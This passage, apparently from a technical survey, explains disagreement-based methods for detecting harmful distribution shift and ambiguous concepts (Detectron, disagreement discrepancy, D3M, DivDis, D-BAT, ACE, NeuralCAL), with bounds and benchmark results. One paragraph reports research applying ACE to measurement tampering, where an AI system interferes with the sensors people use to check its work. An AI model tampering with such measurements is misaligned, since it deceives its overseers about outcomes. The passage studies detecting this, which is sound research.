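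If two networks fit every training label, any input on which they differ lies in DIS(V), so a search for such inputs can miss parts of the region but can't include anything outside it. Real networks usually fit nearly all the labels, which puts them in the near-best set instead. How much of the region a method finds depends on which networks it requires to disagree and on how many inputs. Some methods are monitors, which raise an alarm about a deployed classifier, and others are concept ensembles, which are meant to recover the rival concepts.

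### Detectron

*A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan, 2022) turned Rejectron into a practical monitor called Detectron. Like Rejectron, Detectron looks for rival classifiers by training on the deployment inputs with the deployed classifier's labels flipped. With more than two classes, the loss is lowest when the network spreads its probability evenly over the classes the deployed classifier did not choose.

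Rejectron gives the training labels priority by copying every training input many times, which is impractical for a large dataset. Detectron instead gives each of N deployment inputs a weight of 1/(N + 1). With 20 deployment inputs, disagreeing on all of them counts for 20/21, slightly less than getting one more training label right.

Detectron works in rounds, as Rejectron does, and trains each new network only on the inputs where the earlier ones still agree with the classifier. It then computes the share of inputs on which at least one network disagrees with the classifier. This share approximates the deployment mass q because it combines the disagreements of many rivals, but it misses any input whose label the training runs fail to flip.

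Ginsberg and colleagues first consider a version that trains on some deployment inputs and measures disagreement on others. If P and Q are the same, a network is equally likely to disagree more often on n new deployment inputs or on n new training-like inputs, and sometimes the two counts tie. The chance of more disagreements in deployment is therefore at most

½ (1 − C(2n, n)/4ⁿ),

where C(2n, n) is the number of ways to choose n items from 2n. For n = 10 this is about 41%, so a higher chance proves that the distributions differ.

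Splitting a sample of ten or twenty inputs would leave too few for a reliable estimate, so Detectron trains the networks and measures their disagreement on the same inputs, which inflates the disagreement rate. To correct for this, it trains a second set of networks to disagree on unseen inputs from P and raises an alarm only if the disagreement rate on the deployment inputs is significantly higher than on the inputs from P.

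### Disagreement discrepancy

Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, used a similar search to bound a classifier's error after deployment. The disagreement discrepancy between a classifier h and a rival h′ is the rise in their disagreement from training to deployment:

Δ(h, h′) = Q(h(x) ≠ h′(x)) − P(h(x) ≠ h′(x)).

If the rival is the target h\*, the two terms are the classifier's errors under Q and P. The error under Q is therefore the error under P plus Δ(h, h\*). Nobody can calculate Δ(h, h\*) without deployment labels, so the method trains a critic, a network that makes the discrepancy as large as it can. If the critic's discrepancy is at least as large as the target's, then

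error under Q ≤ error under P + Δ(h, critic),

apart from a correction for the finite samples. The condition is plausible because the critic exists to disagree with h, whereas nobody chose the target for that purpose. But it can fail if the search for a critic goes badly.

Suppose a HappyFaces classifier classifies images by their caption, the labellers meant it to use the facial expression, and 10% of deployment images are cross-type, split equally between the two kinds. A critic that finds the expression rule has a discrepancy of 10%, which matches the classifier's true error. A critic that finds only the AND rule has a discrepancy of 5%, so a poor search gives a bound that looks better but is wrong, because it is half the true error.

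### A flaw in the training losses

Two labels either match or differ, so gradient-based training cannot maximise disagreement directly. It instead minimises a smooth loss, which is meant to produce a network that disagrees often. In *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (December 2025), Marchant, Cullen and colleagues proved that minimising the losses used in Detectron and in Rosenfeld and Garg's method does not always maximise the discrepancy when there are more than two classes, even with unlimited data and a critic that can be any function.

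An example with ten classes shows why. If an input is five times as likely in deployment as in training, and the two parts of the loss have equal weight, the critic should disagree with the classifier on that input, because disagreeing improves the deployment term five times as much as it worsens the training term. But Detectron's loss is lowest when the critic gives the classifier's label a probability of 1/6 (about 17%) and spreads the rest evenly over the other nine classes, at about 9% each. The classifier's label is still the most probable, so the critic agrees with the classifier.

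With ten classes and equal weights, Detectron's loss fails in this way for inputs that are between 1 and 9 times as likely in deployment as in training. For Rosenfeld and Garg's loss, the range is 1 to 1.8 times. In this ideal analysis, the problem does not arise for completely correlated concepts, because they differ only on inputs with probability zero in training.

Marchant and colleagues propose a loss that penalises only the probability the critic gives to the classifier's label, however it divides the rest. In the example, the critic can then disagree by putting the remaining 5/6 on a single class. They state that this loss is consistent for any number of classes. The example suggests that this claim needs qualifying, because a critic that still spreads the 5/6 evenly reaches the same minimum but disagrees only if we count any probability below one half as rejecting the classifier's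 label.

In tests on 130 combinations of shifts and models from 11 image benchmarks, the new loss found the largest discrepancy of any loss tested in almost 80% of cases, though the true maximum is unknown. The new loss also made the error bounds more reliable, but under both losses the bounds failed more often than they should when the user asked for high confidence.

Marchant and colleagues then altered some of the deployment images to make the bounds fail. The new loss gave the largest discrepancy in 87.5% of cases when no images were altered and in every case when half were. They also used it in Detectron to try to detect a shift in heart disease records with five levels of severity. The table gives the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a shifted sample gets a higher score than an unshifted one.

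| Deployment inputs | Original loss | New loss |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.821 | 0.908 |
| 20 | 0.913 | 0.984 |
| 50 | 0.995 | 1.000 |

With two classes, all three losses are equivalent, so the flaw does not affect earlier results on two-class problems.

### D3M

Both kinds of critic need the original training data and a new training run whenever a batch of deployment inputs arrives. Nguyen and colleagues designed D3M, short for Disagreement-Driven Deterioration Monitoring, to avoid both. It has three stages:

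1. **Train.** The developer trains a network whose last layer outputs a probability distribution over class scores for each input, instead of one fixed set of scores. The deployed classifier averages over this distribution.
2. **Calibrate.** D3M takes a batch of m held-out inputs from P and draws thousands of alternative sets of labels from the last layer. It records the largest share of the batch on which any set differs from the classifier's labels. Repeating this on many batches shows how large the maximum usually is when nothing has changed.
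3. **Deploy.** D3M calculates the same maximum for m deployment inputs. If the result falls in the top α of the calibration values, it raises an alarm.

In their experiments, Nguyen and colleagues drew 5,000 sets of labels per batch and used 1,000 calibration batches. After calibration, D3M only has to run the network forwards, so a hospital could use it without keeping the training patients' records.

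D3M's maximum is meant to approximate ρ, the largest disagreement with a single rival, whereas Detectron's rate approximates q. But D3M draws the labels for different inputs independently, so a set of labels need not come from any single hypothesis. Its maximum depends only on the network's uncertainty about each input. If a HappyFaces network is as confident in the caption on cross-type images as on matching ones, the maximum will not rise and D3M will not raise an alarm.

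### The bound and its assumptions

The theorems concern an idealised D3M that searches the near-best set exactly. Let e be the set's error limit, so the deployed classifier and all its rivals are wrong on at most a fraction e of inputs from P. Let d′ be the set's VC dimension. As before, b is the largest disagreement between a rival and the classifier under P, and ρ is the largest under Q. Let ξ be the largest disagreement discrepancy in the set, which is the largest rise in disagreement from P to Q for any single rival.

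Two hypotheses with errors of at most e differ on at most 2e of inputs, so b is at most 2e. Since ρ is at least ξ, the gap between ρ and b is at least ξ − 2e. Putting this gap into the uniform convergence count from the previous section gives the bound. If ρ is greater than b, the idealised monitor detects the shift with probability close to 1 − α, at a false-alarm rate close to α, once m is of order

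(d′ + ln(1/α)) / (ξ − 2e)².

For example, if ξ is 30% and e is 5%, the gap is at least 20 points. If e is 10%, the guaranteed gap is only 10 points, and the bound requires four times as many inputs. If e is 15% or more, the bound gives no guarantee.

The proof assumes two classes, independent inputs, a target inside H, and a labelling rule that does not change after deployment. It also requires enough training labels that networks with low training error also have low error under P. Both guarantees contain an extra term of order exp(d − nε₀²), where n is the number of training labels and ε₀ is the allowed difference between these two errors. The term becomes small only when n exceeds d/ε₀². For a network with a VC dimension d of one million and an ε₀ of one percentage point, this means ten billion labels, ignoring constants.

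Nguyen and colleagues want an alarm to mean that accuracy has fallen, but no real shift can meet the condition they give for disagreement to imply this. The condition requires a rival's disagreement with the classifier to rise by at least 2(κ + ε), where κ is an upper bound on the total variation distance and ε is the rival's training error. Disagreement can never rise by more than the total variation distance, which is at most κ. An alarm shows that the training labels are compatible with a fall in accuracy, and only deployment labels can show whether one has happened.

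### Where D3M provably fails

D3M compares the largest disagreement in deployment with the largest in training, and these may come from different rivals. Suppose there are two:

| Rival | Disagreement in training | Disagreement in deployment |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 8% |
| B | 10% | 4% |

Disagreement with A rises by 7 points, but the monitor records a fall, because B sets the baseline at 10% and the deployment maximum is only 8%. Nguyen and colleagues prove that whenever ρ is at most b, the chance of detection is only of the order of the false-alarm rate α, however many deployment inputs arrive. Raising α would catch more shifts but produce more false alarms.

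A more accurate classifier can remove the problem. Since B and the classifier differ on 10% of training inputs, at least one of them is wrong on 5% or more. If the error limit is below 5%, B cannot be in the near-best set, and without B the baseline falls to 1%. Disagreement discrepancy also avoids the problem, by comparing each rival with its own baseline.

### Results on medical and image data

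Nguyen and colleagues tested D3M on three public datasets where the shift is known to reduce accuracy:

- **Heart disease:** the classifier learns from patients in Cleveland and Hungary and then receives patients from Switzerland and Long Beach, California.
- **CIFAR-10.1:** the deployment images come from a later attempt to reproduce the CIFAR-10 collection of small photographs. Many classifiers do slightly worse on them.
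- **Camelyon17:** the task is to spot cancer in images of lymph node tissue, and the deployment images come from a hospital that is not in the training data.

The table shows the percentage of shifted samples that each monitor flagged, with a target false-alarm rate of 10%.

| Dataset and monitor | 10 inputs | 20 | 50 | 100 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease, D3M | 38 | 25 | 69 | 93 | 99 |
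| Heart disease, Detectron | 24 | 57 | 82 | – | – |
| CIFAR-10.1, D3M | 40 | 45 | 74 | 91 | 99 |
| CIFAR-10.1, Detectron | 37 | 54 | 83 | – | – |
| Camelyon17, D3M | 89 | 93 | 99 | 100 | 100 |
| Camelyon17, Detectron | 97 | 100 | 96 | – | – |

With 20 to 50 inputs, Detectron usually detects more shifts than D3M, and D3M's results vary widely between runs. On the heart disease data with 50 inputs, D3M's standard deviation is 33 percentage points. With 200 inputs, D3M detects nearly every shift.

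These figures are probably optimistic. Nguyen and colleagues chose D3M's settings partly by how well they detected the same shifts used in the test, which a developer could not do for an unknown shift. They also repeated the training until they had ten runs with a false-alarm rate below 10% on held-out data, and averaged only those. A developer could select runs this way too, since it needs no deployment data.

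The hospital data cover more than 200,000 patients at seven hospitals, and the classifier predicts which patients will die within 14 days. Nguyen and colleagues trained it on records from before 2018 and tracked its performance every six months through the end of 2021. Its performance hardly changed, and D3M raised fewer false alarms than the methods it was compared with. In a second test, they trained on patients aged 18 to 52, then mixed in patients over 85, whose death rate was about 8%, compared with 0.8% for the younger group. Performance fell as the share of older patients grew, and D3M detected the change about as well as the best alternatives. This test is weaker evidence for disagreement in particular, because methods that test only for a change in the inputs also detected the shift.

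### DivDis and D-BAT

A monitor detects that some rival disagrees, but it doesn't necessarily identify a useful one. Concept ensembles are meant to produce the rivals themselves so that a person can choose between them.

In *Diversify and Disambiguate*, Lee and colleagues introduce DivDis, a method that trains one network with several output layers, called heads. Every head must fit the training labels. DivDis also makes the heads' labels statistically independent across the deployment inputs by minimising their mutual information, which is zero when knowing one head's label does not help to predict another's. It does not require the heads to give opposite labels, because a head and its exact reverse rely on the same feature. An optional second penalty stops a head from giving every deployment input the same label.

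A person then labels the few inputs on which the heads differ most, and DivDis keeps the head that gets the most right. In one version of the Waterbirds dataset, every training image shows a waterbird on water or a landbird on land. On this version, DivDis did better with four such labels than two fine-tuning methods did with 128. It reached 82% accuracy on the hardest combination of bird and background. Two independently trained networks reached 36% with the same selection step, so most of the gain came from training the heads to differ.

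The number of heads limits which rivals DivDis can return. In a two-dimensional example, 20 linear heads covered the whole range of boundaries that fit the labels. When there are equal numbers of the four kinds of HappyFaces image, the expression and caption rules are independent, so two heads that learn these rules minimise the loss. The two heads disagree on every cross-type image, so they reveal the whole region of disagreement. But neither head is right if the labellers meant that both rules must hold.

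D-BAT, from Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, trains its networks one after another. It first trains an ordinary network and freezes it. The second network must fit the same labels while minimising

−log(probability that the two networks give different labels),

averaged over the unlabelled inputs. The penalty reaches zero only if the two networks disagree on every one of these inputs. The method also depends on what the first network learned. If that network mixes expression and caption, the second network is pushed towards the opposite of a mixture, which may not be a concept that anyone would recognise.

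### ACE and the mix rate

Daniels and colleagues noticed that both losses assume a particular amount of disagreement. They define the mix rate as the probability that at least two concepts in a chosen set disagree about a deployment input. The mix rate equals the deployment mass q when the version space V consists of exactly those concepts, but q can be larger when V also contains other hypotheses.

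Suppose 10% of HappyFaces deployment images are cross-type. The expression and caption rules then agree on 90% of images, so they are far from independent. DivDis gives this correct pair a penalty of 0.37 (using natural logarithms), while a pair of heads that disagreed on half the images could have a penalty of zero. D-BAT penalises the correct pair on the 90% of images where they agree. Daniels and colleagues prove that the correct concepts minimise D-BAT's penalty only at a mix rate of 100%. The correct concepts minimise DivDis's penalty only at the mix rate that makes them independent, which is 50% when each concept gives the label 1 half the time.

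ACE replaces this fixed assumption with a lower bound that the user sets. With two heads, each training step on deployment inputs works as follows:

1. For every image, calculate the probability that the first head says 0 and the second says 1, and the probability of the reverse.
2. For each of the two patterns, pick the k images with the highest probability, where k comes from the lower bound.
3. Train the heads to give those images those labels with more confidence, and leave the other images alone.

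If there are 1,000 images and the lower bound is 10%, k is 50 for each pattern. The correct concepts have zero loss as long as at least 50 images belong to each pattern. If only 10% of images are cross-type but the user sets the bound at 50%, k is 250, and ACE has to make the heads disagree on 400 images where the concepts agree. To reduce this problem, ACE raises k gradually from zero during training.

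The proof treats the deployment data as one large set, but ACE works on small batches. For the image tasks, a batch has 64 deployment images, so k is 3 for each pattern at a bound of 10%. Even if the true mix rate is exactly 10%, about 37% of batches contain fewer than three images of a given pattern. In those batches, the heads have to disagree on an image where the concepts agree.

### What happens when the assumed rate is wrong

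Daniels and colleagues compared the methods on six datasets in which two concepts agree on every training input. One was a set of points in a plane, and two were made by joining pairs of small pictures, such as a digit and a vehicle. The others were Waterbirds; the CelebA face photographs, with hair colour and gender as the concepts; and MultiNLI, where the presence of negation words predicts whether one sentence contradicts another. They set the mix rate of the unlabelled data to 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%, and ran every configuration three times. They scored each method by its average accuracy on both concepts and compared the results with standard training.

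| Method | Best mix rates | When the true rate differs |
|---|---|---|
| ACE, bound of 10% | 10%, where it beats all other methods | Gets worse as the rate rises |
| ACE, bound of 50% | 50% and above, where it beats all other methods | Does poorly below 50% |
| DivDis | 50% | Gets worse in both directions |
| D-BAT | 100% | Gets worse as the rate falls |

If the bound is too low, ACE trains on only some of the informative inputs, and if it is too high, the heads learn false disagreements. D-BAT had a low median score at every mix rate. Daniels and colleagues attribute this to datasets where neither concept is much simpler than the other, so the first network learns a mixture of the two.

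Daniels and colleagues used the true test labels to match heads to concepts, so the score measures whether the heads contain the two concepts, not whether a user could find them. The best bound also depends on knowing the mix rate, which is close to what a developer wants to find out.

Daniels and colleagues tried to estimate the true mix rate. If the assumed bound is below the true rate, ACE can reach a low loss on held-out deployment data. Once the bound exceeds the true rate, the loss should rise, because the heads must disagree on examples where the concepts agree. Running ACE with a range of bounds and looking for this rise gave a very strong signal on the artificial image datasets and a moderate one on Waterbirds and CelebA. They used the true mix rates to choose the cut-off for what counted as a rise, so the method may not work as well on new data.

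ACE was also applied to measurement tampering, in which an AI system interferes with the sensors that people use to check its work. During training, the sensors are always accurate, so "the outcome was good" and "every sensor reported a good outcome" are perfectly correlated. In the unlabelled data, about 10% of the positive cases were fake. With a bound of 10%, ACE came within one percentage point of the best method on one of two benchmarks and clearly beat the simple baselines on the other. Unlike ACE, the best method on both benchmarks looks for cases where some sensors contradict others, so it needs tampering attempts that partly fail.

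### Can a network disagree anywhere?

For a class that can fit any labels, every new input is in the region of disagreement, and large networks are close to being such a class. A search might then find rivals that disagree on any inputs, including those on which every sensible concept agrees. Nguyen and colleagues prove that ξ equals the total variation distance minus a term that reflects the limits of the near-best set. For a very flexible class this term is close to zero, so a monitor that measures ξ becomes a novelty detector, which a new typeface would set off.

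Detectron and D3M therefore compare the disagreement rate with a baseline rate measured on new inputs from P, and raise no alarm if a network can disagree just as easily on those. Ginsberg and colleagues argue that disagreement should be harder on inputs from P, because a network that changes its answer on an ordinary image tends to lose accuracy on similar ones. They therefore keep the original training procedure, including its regularisation, and check that each rival still does well on unseen inputs from P. The baseline prevents many false alarms, but it does not separate ambiguity from novelty. An image in a new typeface is also easier to relabel than an ordinary one, because few training images resemble it. If a network can relabel everything, both rates are 100% and the monitor never raises an alarm.

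ACE instead limits disagreement to selected inputs, so the heads are not pushed apart on every image, but the user's bound still forces some disagreement. With a bound of 10% and no cross-type images, ACE picks the images on which the heads happen to differ most and pushes the heads further apart on them. This disagreement is not evidence of ambiguity, which is why the loss on held-out data matters. Daniels and colleagues also warn that heads may come to disagree over unrelated features as long as they fit the training labels.

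A third response is to restrict the hypothesis class, which can prevent spurious disagreement but can also hide the concept that the labellers intended. When Marchant and colleagues repeated Rosenfeld and Garg's experiments, the critic was a single linear layer that transformed the frozen classifier's class scores. Such a critic has far too few parameters to relabel images at will, but it can use only the information in those scores. If a HappyFaces network's scores depend on the caption alone, every critic's output does too, and no critic can find the expression rule. Similarly, D3M's last layer can use only features that the rest of the network has learned to extract.

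### What NeuralCAL guarantees

NeuralCAL restricts the class on theoretical grounds. Zhu and Nowak (2022), in *Active Learning with Neural Networks*, start from an assumption about the labels and choose a network just large enough to represent them. Inputs have D coordinates between 0 and 1, and η(x) is the probability that input x has the label 1. The analysis makes two assumptions:

- **Smoothness.** η and its derivatives up to order k never exceed 1 in size.
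- **Few borderline inputs.** The probability that η(x) is within τ of one half is at most a constant times τ^β. A larger β means fewer inputs with nearly random labels.

Networks of a suitable size can approximate every such η closely, while their VC dimension stays at about ε^(−D/(k(1 + β))), apart from logarithmic factors. They cannot fit arbitrary labels on larger sets of inputs. NeuralCAL then requests labels much as CAL does, and reaches an error within about ε of the best possible after a number of labels of order

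θ(ε^(β/(1 + β))) · ε^(−(D + 2k)/(k(1 + β))),

again apart from logarithmic factors. With ten coordinates, ten derivatives, β = 1 and ε = 1%, this is 1,000 · θ, where θ is at most 10. A passive learner needs on the order of 10,000. NeuralCAL's bound is therefore never worse, and it is better whenever θ is below its maximum.

The bound depends heavily on the number of coordinates. For images of 28 by 28 pixels, with two derivatives and β and ε as before, the second factor is about 10³⁹⁴. Zhu and Nowak also give a version in which the classifier may abstain at a loss of 0.49. It needs only a power of log(1/ε) labels and no assumption about borderline inputs, though η must still be smooth.

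Both guarantees concern average error on the distribution that supplies the inputs for labelling. They do not carry over to a different deployment distribution, because smoothness determines very little about inputs far from the training data. The first derivatives are at most 1, so η can change by no more than the total change in pixel values. If η is 0.9 for a training image, the assumption guarantees the label 1 only for images that differ from it by less than 0.4 in total, which is less than the change of 1 from turning a single pixel from black to white.
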